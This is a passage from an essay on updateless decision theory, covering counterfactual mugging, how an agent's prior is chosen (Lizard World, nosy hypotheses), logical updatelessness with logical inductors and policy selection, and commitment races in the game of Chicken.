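A prior that favors short programs also depends on the choice of computer, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Dai objects that this choice puts information into a prior that was supposed to contain none. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepts this. In the comments under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, she wrote that she expects a right class of priors but no uniquely correct prior. Two priors μ and ν belong to the same class if there is a constant *C* such that μ ≤ *C*ν and ν ≤ *C*μ.

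This is reassuring for an agent that updates, since enough evidence will overcome any constant, but for an updateless agent the constant never goes away. Priors that give heads a probability of 0.5 and 0.005 are within a factor of 100, yet an agent using 0.5 pays Omega and an agent using 0.005 refuses.

The designers could give the agent their own present beliefs instead. It would then make only bets they think good, and it would never sacrifice anything for worlds they think absurd. But it would also pass up every bet whose outcome they already knew. If they have seen the coin land tails, *h* is zero and the agent refuses to pay. Designers also don't always agree. One who gives heads a 2% chance puts the expected value of paying at $102, while a colleague who gives it 0.5% wants the agent to refuse.

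The agent could also pretend to know very little and choose from a standpoint that other agents could share. Suppose Omega tosses a coin to decide which of two agents to ask for $100, and pays the other one $10,000 if the agent it asks agrees. A selfish agent that knows it is the one being asked will refuse. If both choose as though they didn't yet know which role they would have, each values a policy of agreeing at $4,950. Choosing this way is attractive for agents that can often help one another, as long as each has good reason to think the others choose the same way.

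More than one prior can represent ignorance. Dai says that the prior "must represent a state of total ignorance", but that he sees no way to write one down without putting some information into it. MBlume's marble shows how this could matter. If you treat red and blue as equally likely, paying is worth nothing. If you distinguish crimson from scarlet and treat the three colours as equally likely, red has a probability of two thirds and paying is worth 333 units. If you distinguish two shades of blue instead, paying is worth minus 333 units. Agents that want to share a standpoint would first have to agree on how to divide up the possibilities, and they might prefer different divisions.

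### Paying every week for one toss

Demski offers a case meant to challenge the use of any fixed prior. Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and the agent hands over $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100, explaining that it is still using last week's toss. The prior probability of heads is still one half, so the agent pays again. In the third week, the agent asks how long this will go on, and Omega replies that it will come every week forever. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week, provided it predicted that the agent would have paid that week on tails.

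UDT recommends paying every time. To keep the totals finite, suppose that the agent counts a dollar next week as worth 0.999 of a dollar this week. Before the toss, always paying is worth

$4,950 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = $4.95 million.

After the coin lands tails, the same policy has a present cost of $100,000. By the prior, paying in only some weeks is better than never paying but worse than always paying, so stopping never looks better in any week. Yet after a hundred weeks the agent has given away $10,000 because of a possible world that it has known for almost two years is not the actual one.

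Several readers were not persuaded. One said he would keep paying, and another said the case was no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, which is correct about the arithmetic. Demski conceded that the example would probably persuade only people who already agreed with him. A person might reasonably stop when the payments caused hardship, but Demski rules out this reason by assuming that the agent can afford them and values every dollar equally.

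One may still feel that heads should count for less the longer one has lived with tails. Evidence can't explain this, because the agent was already certain of tails in the first week. If it stops paying in the hundredth week, it must have lowered the weight of heads below 1/101 for some other reason. Demski's *Eventual Learning* condition, which requires an agent to move its prior forward as it learns, would make it do so sooner or later. Anyone who thinks the first payment was right and the hundredth wrong needs some such rule for changing the weights, and that rule can't be derived from the coin itself.

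### Lizard World

His other case shows how an unlikely hypothesis can take over an updateless agent's decisions. The agent might have found itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they give a large reward to any agent whose policy on Earth is to refuse counterfactual muggings. (Their own offer is a counterfactual mugging, so they make an exception for it.)

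Let ε be the prior probability of Lizard World and *R* the reward. Assume that on Earth the agent will meet Omega once. A policy of refusing is worth ε*R* and a policy of paying is worth (1 − ε) × 4,950, so the agent refuses when

ε*R* > (1 − ε) × 4,950.

Demski gives Lizard World a probability of 50%, so any reward above $4,950 is enough to make the agent refuse the mugging. At a probability of 0.001, the reward has to be about $4.95 million, and at one in a million, about $4.95 billion. If the agent expects a hundred muggings on Earth, each with its own coin, the lizards have to offer a hundred times as much to make it refuse them all.

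An updateless agent on Earth keeps giving Lizard World this weight even when it is certain that it isn't in Lizard World. No-mega affected a single deal in the same way, but the lizards can affect the agent's behaviour every time it meets a predictor.

People who say that UDT pays Omega are therefore assuming that nothing else in the prior bears on the decision. The assumption is harmless in a short puzzle, which would be hard to discuss without it, but Demski thinks it is a large one for an agent with a broad prior. Solomonoff's prior gives weight to a vast number of peculiar worlds, and a Lizard World whose program is only ten bits longer than Earth's would have roughly a thousandth of Earth's weight.

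A commenter asked whether this problem was special to UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might believe that a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat them. Demski agreed that updateful agents have this problem too, but argued that they can handle it better. They can revise the probability of such a God as evidence comes in, and their designers can correct the agents' estimates of how good the outcomes will be. For example, if an updateful agent starts at even odds and makes two independent observations that are each a thousand times more likely on Earth than in Lizard World, its odds for Lizard World fall to one in a million. An updateless agent with the same observations would still give the lizards half the weight. Both kinds of agent can start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses, but Demski doubts that such a prior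 would rule out Lizard World.

Such worlds might also cancel out. For every Lizard World there might be an Anti-Lizard World that rewards paying, and a commenter argued that UDT goes wrong only if one side has more weight. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, though he still thought it improbable that everything would cancel. If the rewards are large, a small imbalance can be enough to make the agent refuse. Suppose Lizard World has a probability of 0.001 and Anti-Lizard World 0.0009, and both offer $100 million. Refusing has an expected value of $100,000, while paying has an expected value of about $94,941 ($90,000 from Anti-Lizard World and $4,941 from Omega), so the agent refuses. If both worlds offered $10 million instead, it would pay.

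Another remedy is to limit the influence of large rewards. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, discusses seemingly worthless offers that an expected-utility maximizer accepts because the promised payoff is so big. It proposes a prior probability that falls in proportion to the size of the promise, which limits the possible loss. For the lizards, ε would be *c*/*R* for some constant *c*, so ε*R* could never exceed *c* however much they offered. If *c* were $1,000, a single Lizard World that offered $4,950 or more couldn't outweigh Omega. But five such worlds together could, and a broad prior contains many more.

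All this favours using the designers' present beliefs as the prior, since they presumably give lizards almost no weight. But a prior narrow enough to exclude every strange world might also exclude something true that the agent will need to learn.

### Not knowing what one's own prior is

Demski imagines a Bayesian objecting that UDT does badly in the actual world only for a good reason, which is that some other possible world benefits more. If the agent really gives Lizard World that much weight, the Bayesian says, it is right to refuse Omega. Demski replies that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good. People who set up decision problems stipulate a good prior, but an agent in the world has no guarantee of one.

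The opponent answers that priors are subjective, and that an agent has nothing better to trust than its own prior because that is the best description of reality it can give. He cites *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, in which Ben Levinstein shows that an agent assessing possible beliefs by how useful they will be for later decisions tends to rate its own beliefs highest. For example, under a logarithmic score, someone who thinks a coin is fair expects to score −0.69 by stating a probability of 0.5, and a worse −1.20 by stating 0.9.

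Demski answers that the argument works only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice may think that Bob has better beliefs than hers without knowing what they are. If Bob has looked at the coin and she hasn't, she expects him to score 0, which is better than her −0.69. For the same reason, she may expect her future beliefs to be better than her present ones. So an agent can accept its prior as the best it can state today and still think a better one exists.

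The opponent objects that Alice doesn't need a separate step in which she changes her prior, because she can simply plan to use Bob's beliefs once she learns what they are. Demski replies that Alice would have to represent in advance every set of beliefs Bob might have, and those beliefs might be as complicated as her own or more so. Waiting and adopting the better beliefs may take less computation than planning for every possible version of them. Demski doesn't want to rely on this reply alone, because it suggests that UDT would still be the ideal for an agent with unlimited computing power.

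Demski therefore asks the opponent to suppose that we know exactly what people value and have a working UDT computer, so that we only have to choose its prior. The opponent would use "exactly our own prior", because a broader prior would sacrifice things we care about for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might turn down bets that we would endorse. But nobody knows exactly what the human prior is. Suppose researchers have narrowed it down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and only the AI will be able to find out which is correct. Suppose also that P₁ is correct, and that giving P₂ even half the weight would be catastrophic by our standards. The opponent agrees that the AI should update on which candidate is correct. Demski then says that people are in the same position as this AI, since they are still working out which prior to use, and so they shouldn't commit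 to a best guess either.

The commenter cousin_it doubted that the AI would have to update. He imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and one that loses $10,000, and a long computation that reveals which is which. An ordinary UDT agent would do the computation and open the right envelope. Without time for that, it would open neither, because opening one at random has an expected value of −$4,950. He asked why the agent's policy, which can depend on what it finds out, shouldn't also depend on which prior turns out to be ours.

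Demski replied with the example of an AI that thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. It can produce 90 units of value by making puppies if people value puppies, or 100 by making rainbows if they value rainbows. If value under each hypothesis is counted only in the worlds where that hypothesis is true, making whichever people value has an expected value of 95, and always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. So the AI finds out what people value and acts accordingly, as cousin_it expected.

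The result changes if the hypotheses are what Demski calls "nosy neighbors". Under a nosy puppy hypothesis, puppies have value even in worlds where people value rainbows, and under a nosy rainbow hypothesis, rainbows have value even in worlds where people value puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth 100, while finding out what people value first is still worth 95, so the AI makes rainbows whatever it discovers.

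The same trick works with priors. Suppose P₁ gives Lizard World no probability and P₂ gives it 1%, and the lizards there pay the AI $1 million if it would refuse Omega. The AI starts with even odds on whether P₁ or P₂ is our prior, and later finds out which it is. Ordinary lizards pay if the AI would refuse after finding out that our prior is P₂. Nosy lizards pay only if it would refuse whichever prior turned out to be ours.

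| If P₁ is ours | If P₂ is ours | Value with ordinary lizards | Value with nosy lizards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Pay | $4,925 | $4,925 |
| Pay | Refuse | $7,475 | $2,475 |
| Refuse | Pay | $2,450 | $2,450 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $5,000 | $5,000 |

With ordinary lizards, the best policy is to do what the correct prior recommends, so the AI can be updateless and still learn. With nosy lizards, the AI does best to refuse in both cases, so it will turn Omega down even after finding that P₁ is ours, although P₁ doesn't allow for lizards.

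cousin_it couldn't see what a nosy hypothesis would mean, such as valuing paperclips even in the world where one values staples. Demski said his argument didn't require these hypotheses to make sense, because a broad prior contains plenty of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. That seems right for a broad prior, but the problem is less worrying if the designers can write down a short list of candidate priors and check that none of them is nosy.

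Another commenter thought that updating on which prior is ours could be as dangerous as any other update. Our beliefs are part of the world, and a predictor could punish an agent for updating on them. Demski was willing to assume this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory still behaves reasonably if it does.

### Whether a prior can be correct

By the end of the dialogue, Demski has moved from looking for "our" prior to looking for "the correct" one. He accepts that this makes him a kind of realist about probability, though he calls the standard "subjectively objective" and compares it to Yudkowsky's view of morality. Accuracy alone can't be the standard, because the most accurate prior for a coin that landed tails gives tails a probability of 1, and an agent that used it would never pay Omega. When we call the coin fair, we judge a probability of one half to be correct by some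 standard other than how well it matches the result of this toss.

Demski suggests what could make a prior correct for coins. He regards a toss as fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses in which heads comes up about half the time, with no further pattern that he could exploit. This gives a reason to use one half however a particular toss lands. The suggestion is much harder to apply to Lizard World, which doesn't belong to any sequence of worlds whose frequencies someone could count. So one might think there is a correct prior for Omega's coin but doubt that there is one for Lizard World.

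Kosoy thinks the prior is clearly subjective. She argues that agents with a given prior will tend to flourish in the kinds of universe to which it gives most weight, and that no prior is best in all of them. Dai told her he would find "subjective/arbitrary" an unsatisfying answer to how to choose a prior. Schwarz takes a position between these. In an earlier blog discussion, he wrote that many different priors are equally rational, within limits, and wondered whether he thought so because he had no determinate prior himself. He would still call it irrational to have started out confident that spacetime is non-Euclidean, even though that turned out to be true.

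On Schwarz's view, an updateless agent can sometimes act without knowing which prior is best. If every reasonable prior for the coin gives heads at least 1%, paying is better under all of them, because the threshold for paying is just below 1%. But suppose reasonable priors for Lizard World range from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the reward for refusing there is $10 million. Then the better choice depends on the prior. Refusing is worth $10,000 at one in a thousand and $10 at one in a million, while paying is worth about $4,950 at either.

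### Priors as statements of value

In a 2009 post, Dai suggested a reason why these disagreements are hard to settle. He listed four things that the probability of a possible world might mean. It might be one's confidence that only that world is real or, if all possible worlds are real, one's confidence of being in it. It might measure how real the world is. Or, if all possible worlds are real, it might measure how much one cares about that world. Dai found something arbitrary in every reading, but he leaned towards the last, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He also admitted that this reading might just add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

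This reading is appealing partly because UDT's formula multiplies the probability of each world by the utility the agent gets there, and only the product affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent thinks heads has a probability of 1% but values each dollar on heads 99 times as much as a dollar on tails. It multiplies the heads payoffs by 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 and the tails payoffs by 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so it ranks policies exactly like an agent that believes the coin is fair and values all dollars equally. With an updateful agent, one could tell probability from caring by showing it evidence, which should change its probabilities but not its values. An updateless agent keeps both fixed, so that test isn't available.

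Some readers found the consequences alarming. One asked whether a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste. He also asked why, if no world is more real than another, people shouldn't adopt a wishful-thinking prior, on which everything turns out as they would like. Dai answered that people don't do this because it isn't their actual prior, just as they don't change their values so as to be satisfied with anything. He said they also care what happens in worlds that are harder to improve. As a test, he asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone convinced you that all possible worlds are real. If you wouldn't, you probably already care more about simple worlds than about ones arranged for your benefit. His critic said he would have to think about it, and later pointed to his own memories of wishing for things and not getting them. But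 those memories are evidence, and an updateless agent doesn't use evidence to change the weights it gives to worlds.

Learning more about what exists might not settle the matter either. *relevance of the real measure*, a post to an internet discussion group, presents a thought experiment in which a Great Programmer has created every universe with an algorithm that favours those that are quick to compute. The writer asks why someone who knew this should care about each universe in proportion to the measure the algorithm gives it, rather than some other measure. An updateful agent could use the algorithm's measure to estimate which universe it was in, but the measure is less clearly relevant to an agent deciding how much to sacrifice in one universe for the sake of another.

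At least part of a prior is factual rather than a matter of values. Someone who gives heads 0.5% because a careless friend misreported the coin has made a factual mistake, and we would correct it without asking what she cares about. But the weight an agent gives to a world it is certain it doesn't inhabit, such as the lizards', is much more like a statement of how much that world should matter. If so, designers who give an AI a prior are partly deciding whose interests it will serve and in which worlds, and they can't expect a more intelligent system to discover the right answer from evidence alone.

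Kosoy proposes that an AI should learn its user's prior, with some intuitively appealing measure of a hypothesis's complexity, such as the length of its description in a simple formal language. She adds that learning isn't enough, since the system needs an "ur-prior" to learn with. The designers would have to choose that too. But if the AI updated in the ordinary way while learning about its user, and only then committed itself, plentiful evidence about the user would make the choice of ur-prior matter less.

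## Choosing which information the agent may act on

An AI that updates while it learns about its user, and only then commits itself, acts on some facts and sets others aside, and its designers have to decide which. A coin toss is a fairly easy case, because the coin could have landed the other way. Mathematical facts are harder, because they couldn't have been different and an agent can discover many of them just by thinking.

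### A mugging on a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov works through the version of the mugging that uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for the $100.

Before the agent knows the digit, it has no reason to think odd more likely than even, so the value of paying is the same as with the coin: $4,950 beforehand, and −$100 once the agent knows that the digit is 8. But this time the uncertainty was logical, and the agent could have removed it by calculating the digit.

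An agent can't work out how a coin landed just by thinking, but it can compute a digit of pi, and it may do better not to. Suppose Omega explains the game in advance and lets an updateful agent bind itself to paying. If the agent binds itself before computing the digit, its expected payoff is $4,950. If it computes the digit first, it will refuse to pay when the digit is even. Omega foresees this and pays nothing when the digit is odd, so the agent's expected payoff is zero.

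*should logical probabilities be updateless too* concludes from cases like this that an agent needs a fixed prior over mathematical statements if it is willing to bet on digits of pi and should always do what it would earlier have bound itself to do. It must keep paying Omega even when the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would then be giving up money for the sake of worlds that are impossible, not just non-actual.

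The post takes its problem from Wei Dai, whose version has higher stakes. A digit of pi decides whether an AI that wants only paperclips or one that wants only staples controls the universe. The AI in control can make 10^10 of its favourite objects, or it can hand over control and let the other make 10^20 of its own. Before either knows the digit, each does far better if both agree to hand over control, since a half chance of 10^20 beats a half chance of 10^10. Once the digit is known, the AI in control gets nothing by keeping the agreement. One respondent at first thought it should keep control, because both AIs could compute the digit and take it into account when coordinating. When asked whether the AI should have rewritten itself before it knew the digit, he eventually said he no longer knew what the right decision was.

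### Why an early digit is a weaker case

If Omega used the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4, far fewer people would be tempted to pay. Paying is better under the prior only if the probability of an odd digit is above 1/101. An agent can give the trillionth digit even odds while having excellent beliefs about nearly everything else. To do the same for the second digit, it has to use its beliefs from a time when it knew almost nothing about pi, and its other beliefs were probably poor then too. Abram Demski similarly writes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that paying on easier digits means having "to accept crazier possibilities".

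The argument from what the agent would have wanted earlier also loses its force. As a commenter on the post about logical probabilities pointed out, a causal decision theorist would never have committed to paying on the chance that 1 didn't equal 1, because it would have worked out in advance that this was impossible.

It is also unclear what Omega is predicting. Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if the game depended on whether 0 is odd, and how anyone could work out what an agent would do if it were. Nesov's method is to find the part of the agent's program that computes the digit, replace its answer and run the rest. For a distant digit, all the program's information about it may come from a single routine. Making 0 odd would change much of what the agent believes about numbers, so the replacement would be harder, though Nesov thought the difference was one of degree. Dai replied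 that the result would be more or less arbitrary and would depend on how someone had programmed Omega. He contrasted this with asking what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit was even, which one can answer by running its program on that input. But an agent that checks the digit for itself will detect a false report.

Another suggestion was to compare proof lengths. A false statement implies everything, so if the digit is really odd, one can prove both that the agent would pay if it were even and that the agent would refuse. Omega could go by the shorter proof. A short proof about the agent's program may exist even when disproving "the trillionth digit is even" takes a very long calculation. For "0 is odd", the disproof is immediate, so Omega can no longer learn anything about the agent from the comparison. This fits the intuition that distant digits are more like coins. The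 rule also makes the agent's reward depend on whether the digit happens to be quick to compute, and one commenter asked why the agent should be penalized for that. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that this kind of counterfactual reasoning did not yet have a satisfactory theory, and the proof-length rule is at best a rough substitute.

Some of the reluctance to pay may be suspicion that Omega looks up the digits of pi and approaches people only about the even ones. Nesov rules this out by stipulation, and Omega could reassure the agent by first asking it for a random number and then using the digit at that position. Without such a safeguard, let *m* be the probability that Omega picks only even digits. The probability of an odd digit is then (1 − *m*)/2, which stays above 1/101 unless *m* is more than about 98%, so an updateless agent would have to be very suspicious to refuse on these grounds.

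### What learning gains and what acting on it can lose

Agents usually have good reason to learn things. Suppose an agent must choose an act *a*, and can first learn a fact X for free. The standard result on the value of information is that

Σ_x P(x) · max_a E[U | a, x] ≥ max_a Σ_x P(x) · E[U | a, x].

An agent that learns X before choosing an act has at least as high an expected payoff as one that must pick a single act for every case, because it can still choose the act it would have chosen in ignorance. This result assumes that learning X doesn't itself reduce the payoff or change the probabilities, and that the agent updates correctly. It also assumes that the payoff in each case depends only on what the agent does in that case, which isn't true in counterfactual mugging.

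Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, argues that agents therefore face a trade-off between learning and coordinating with the selves they might have been. He imagines a television host who asks whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. Suppose the host pays *Q* dollars for the right answer, and the agent will also meet Omega, who is using the same digit.

| What the agent does | Expected value before computing the digit |
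| --- | --- |
| Never computes it, guesses for the host and pays Omega | *Q*/2 + 4,950 |
| Computes it, answers the host and refuses Omega if it is even | *Q* |
| Computes it, answers the host and pays Omega if it is even | *Q* + 4,950 |

An agent that cannot avoid acting on what it knows should stay ignorant of the digit unless the host's prize is more than $9,900. But computing the digit and still paying Omega is better than staying ignorant or computing it and refusing to pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection when Soto described updateless agents as scared of learning things. In Yudkowsky's view, an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its past self would have wanted.

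Soto agreed, and said he had been caricaturing. His trade-off concerns whether an agent's *acts* should depend on a fact, and the agent must decide this separately for each fact and each kind of situation. If an act depends on the fact, the agent can fit the act to its actual situation. But its counterparts in other situations may then act differently, and the agent loses whatever a predictor would have given it for acting the same way in all of them. The agent in the table can get both benefits because it knows in advance about both the host and Omega. Real agents seldom know which situations they will meet, or which facts will be useful there. They have to decide using the beliefs they have before learning the facts, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

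Commitment races arise from the same trade-off, because a rival can exploit an agent that adjusts its behaviour to what it infers about the rival's plans.

### Why an agent can't learn everything first

Several of Soto's readers suggested something like this: the agent could learn everything and only then decide which facts to use, for example by quarantining the dangerous ones. Soto responds by asking whether the procedure that makes this choice would choose differently depending on the digit.

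Suppose the agent chooses whether to use the digit after learning it. If the digit is even, the agent sees that using this fact will save it $100, so it refuses to pay. Omega foresees this refusal and would have given the agent nothing if the digit had been odd. An agent that learns the digit is odd would prefer to have been the kind that ignores the digit, but Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have decided if the digit had been even.

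If the procedure's decision doesn't depend on the digit, the agent decides from its other beliefs, as it could have done without computing it. This is just being updateless about the digit. The agent can get the $4,950 this way, but its decision is only as good as those other beliefs.

This argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves agents a good deal of freedom.

An agent can still know the digit and decide how to treat it given everything else it knows. It can settle its policy without consulting the digit and then immediately apply the policy to the digit. But it can't use the digit to test whether using the digit is safe. How much this matters depends on how many facts are harmful to act on. Soto mentions unpublished results by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, according to which updateless policies are not that hard to compute and do well in the long run, provided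 there aren't too many such facts. Soto also thinks agents might notice that whole areas of thought are usually safe.

### Where the boundary could go

Suppose an agent will face two counterfactual muggings, one that depends on a coin flip and another that depends on the trillionth digit of pi, which it will have computed by then. Its prior gives even odds in both cases.

| What the agent updates on | After seeing tails | After computing an even digit | Value beforehand |
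| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Pays | Pays | $9,900 |
| Computations only | Pays | Refuses | $4,950 |
| Observations only | Refuses | Pays | $4,950 |
| Everything | Refuses | Refuses | $0 |

Updating on nothing does best here, but the table assumes a sensible prior over mathematical facts. An agent needs mathematics to work out what its policies would lead to, so one that sets all of it aside can hardly compare them. Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on a version of UDT that is updateless about logic, thinks this makes *logical updatelessness* much harder than the ordinary kind. An agent that sets aside only observations can choose a simple policy at the start for its later selves to follow. When the agent is also learning mathematics, its later selves reason better than the self that chose the policy. The early self has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand,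 and make sure that this agent keeps serving its purposes.

A commenter who replied to Soto would have the agent ignore its observations but act on its computations. He likes this boundary because it never discourages clear thinking and still lets the agent cooperate with predictors in the more common problems. It does badly in muggings that depend on mathematical facts, but he expects these to be rare, and an agent that saw one coming could bind itself or build another agent to deal with it. However, the boundary can discourage thinking in one case. If the agent foresees Omega's game and cannot bind itself, computing the digit costs it $4,950 in expectation.

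Soto first objects that the boundary between the two kinds of fact isn't sharp. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that our beliefs form a single web in which no clear line separates truths of logic from truths about the world. In an example from the discussion of logical probabilities, an ordinary object is locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the answer.

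The commenter didn't see the difficulty. Given a prior over universes and a channel for observations, one can define an agent that updates on whatever it calculates internally and on nothing that comes through the channel. That seems to answer the objection for an agent with a clear design, but the result is strange. An agent that reads in a book that the digit is even would pay Omega, but would refuse if it then checked the book's calculation. Another commenter argued that the distinction holds because a coin toss leaves several consistent possibilities open, while a digit has only one possible value, which enough computing power would reveal. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why an agent without the computing power should care about it.

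Soto's other objection is that some agents may ignore the boundary even if everyone agrees where it is. If he were sure that all other agents would act on their computations, he would too, but some might commit early to gain an advantage over agents that do. The commenter had read Soto's own examples as cases where setting mathematical facts aside leads to terrible decisions, and he asked for a realistic case of bargaining in which it helps.

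Demski discusses a problem that comes closer to what the commenter wanted. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and always puts $1,000 in another box. The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can calculate exactly what the predictor did. If it acts on this calculation, it treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. Even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that chose its policy before doing the calculation would take only the closed box and get $1 million. A powerful agent may often deal with weaker ones that understand roughly how it decides, so this loss could be more common than muggings on digits of pi.

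At the other extreme, Soto reports that Daniel Herrmann advocates updating on everything and dropping talk of counterfactuals. Such an agent gets nothing from either mugging, but it also can't be stuck with a foolish policy from a bad prior after it has learned better. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who always make the bet with the highest expected winnings and may go broke sooner than more cautious ones. He adds that updateful agents might lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, and he doesn't know which effect is stronger.

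Soto expects no simple rule to work, so agents would have to choose case by case. Demski's *coherent care* also argues against the standard updateful theories but allows some kinds of updating. Choosing case by case avoids the worst results of a blanket rule, but the agent has to judge each fact before using it, often with only a vague idea of what the fact will be.

### A lattice of partly updateless agents

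Soto represents the possible commitments as sets. Each set contains the facts that the agent will not act on, and one commitment is more updateless than another if its set contains all the same facts and at least one more. With only the coin and the digit to consider, there are four commitments:

- { }
- {coin}
- {digit}
- {coin, digit}

Neither {coin} nor {digit} contains the other, so neither agent is more updateless than the other. Both are more updateless than the agent with the empty set and less updateless than the agent with {coin, digit}. Mathematicians call an ordering like this a *lattice*, because any two sets have a smallest set that contains both and a largest set that both contain. Ten facts would give 1,024 commitments, which can't all be ranked on a single scale from least to most updateless.

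Real commitments are more complicated. There are infinitely many facts, but an agent can adopt only commitments that a finite program can describe, and it can't list facts it has never conceived of. A commitment may be partly random, or it may be conditional, such as one to act on five facts only if at least three of them are true. An agent can also infer some facts from others. If it ignores how the coin landed but acts on the digit and on whether the coin "matches" the digit, it can work out how the coin landed and will in effect be acting on that too.

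### Letting an early reasoner choose for a later one

To set aside a mathematical fact, an agent needs probabilities from before it knew the fact. *Logical Induction* (2016) introduced *logical inductors*, which can supply them. A logical inductor works like a betting market in mathematical statements. The price of a statement is its probability, and the inductor sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of "the trillionth digit of pi is odd" should stay near one half until the inductor has the means to compute the digit, and then move towards 0 or 1. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), inductors learn from an ongoing process of deduction and from further computation, and they come to trust their own later beliefs.

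An agent that acts on an inductor's latest prices isn't updateless. Garrabrant shows this in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* with an example. An agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and a more powerful predictor doesn't. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. With a reward of $1,000, taking $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 has an expected value of 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $1,010 = $507.50. But when the agent sees a 0, it takes the $10 because that is more than $5, so its expected value overall is only $10.

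In *universal inductors*, Garrabrant set out to make a logically updateless version of Dai's theory. A universal inductor starts with no deductions and treats any it is later shown as evidence, so leaving that evidence out might recover its earlier ignorance. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why one such design doesn't work. The design made the agent updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations. An agent may be unsure which axioms hold and still work out what a program will print. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute in which the agent relies on what it would have gained by following another strategy, but this requires an account of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has.

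Demski's *policy selection* avoids the need for one by using the same inductor twice. Suppose the agent has to act at stage *n*, when the inductor's prices are P_n. It first takes the prices from an earlier stage f(*n*) and chooses

π* = argmax_π E_f(n)[U | the agent follows π],

where π is a program that takes the later prices and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor up to stage *n* and performs π*(P_n). It can use everything the later inductor knows, but only in ways that the earlier one approved.

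Suppose the early inductor can compute the first million digits of pi. If Omega asks about the trillionth digit, the early inductor gives odd and even equal probability and chooses to pay, so the agent pays even after the later inductor finds that the digit is even. If Omega asks about the 10,000th, the early inductor already knows it is 8, so the agent refuses. Using an earlier stage would make the agent pay on more digits, but its policy would come from cruder beliefs. Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" because it offers no guidance on how to choose f, and *Predictable Exploration* likewise asks which is the earliest stage we would be willing to give power.

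One reader proposed adding another layer, with a still earlier inductor deciding how the early one should choose. Soto replied that each added layer protects the agent from more facts it would do better not to act on, but leaves the choice to a less sensible reasoner. He thinks the problem has no general solution, since avoiding both dangers would require already knowing which information to use. His work with Demski, which also used logical inductors, built the learning of mathematical facts into the decision theory itself but still left open exactly what to update on.

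The early reasoner can also keep learning, but more slowly than the later one. An agent built this way might pay Omega for a long time and then stop once the early reasoner had changed its mind. That would suit someone who would pay the first of Omega's weekly demands but not the hundredth, though the designers would have to decide how slowly the early reasoner should learn. One comment under Demski's post recommends following human intuitions about which facts to set aside, because an AI that sets aside too much might hand control to beings we don't think exist, and one that sets aside too little might miss chances to cooperate across possible worlds.

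## Choosing when to commit

When an early reasoner chooses a policy for a later one, the designers have to decide how early it should choose. In counterfactual mugging, the only disadvantage of choosing early is that the agent knows less, because Omega isn't trying to commit first. The decision is harder when there are rivals, because an agent that can predict another can exploit the other's willingness to adapt. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought for very long.

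### Many commitments at once

An ordinary commitment covers one kind of situation, such as Omega asking for $100, while an updateless agent's policy covers every kind. An agent that becomes updateless on Monday has therefore settled that day how it will treat blackmailers, business partners and rivals it has never heard of. It may not have worked out what its policy requires in those cases, but the prior that determines the answer is already in place.

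The game of Chicken shows why an agent might want to do this early. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Each driver's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dare | 3 | −6 |
| Swerve | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the other driver can foresee what the agent will do and always makes the best reply. If the agent plans to wait and adapt, the rival dares, knowing that the agent will then prefer 1 to −6. The agent swerves and gets 1, and the rival gets 3. If the agent has already bound itself to dare, the rival must choose between 1 and −6, so it swerves and the agent gets 3. In the traditional telling, a driver commits by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. A rival with enough foresight can work out from the agent's prior that the agent will dare, without seeing anything.

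Being first is worth two points, and the same reasoning is open to both drivers.

### How two reasonable commitments end in a crash

Suppose the drivers can't see each other's commitments in time, and let *s* be the probability that the other swerves. Daring is worth 3*s* − 6(1 − *s*) = 9*s* − 6, and swerving is worth 2*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + *s*. Daring is better when *s* is above 7/8.

Each driver thinks the other is 90% likely to swerve. Daring then has an expected payoff of 2.1 and swerving 1.9, so both commit to daring for an expected gain of 0.2. Each gets −6, which is 8 less than the 2 each would have got if both had swerved.

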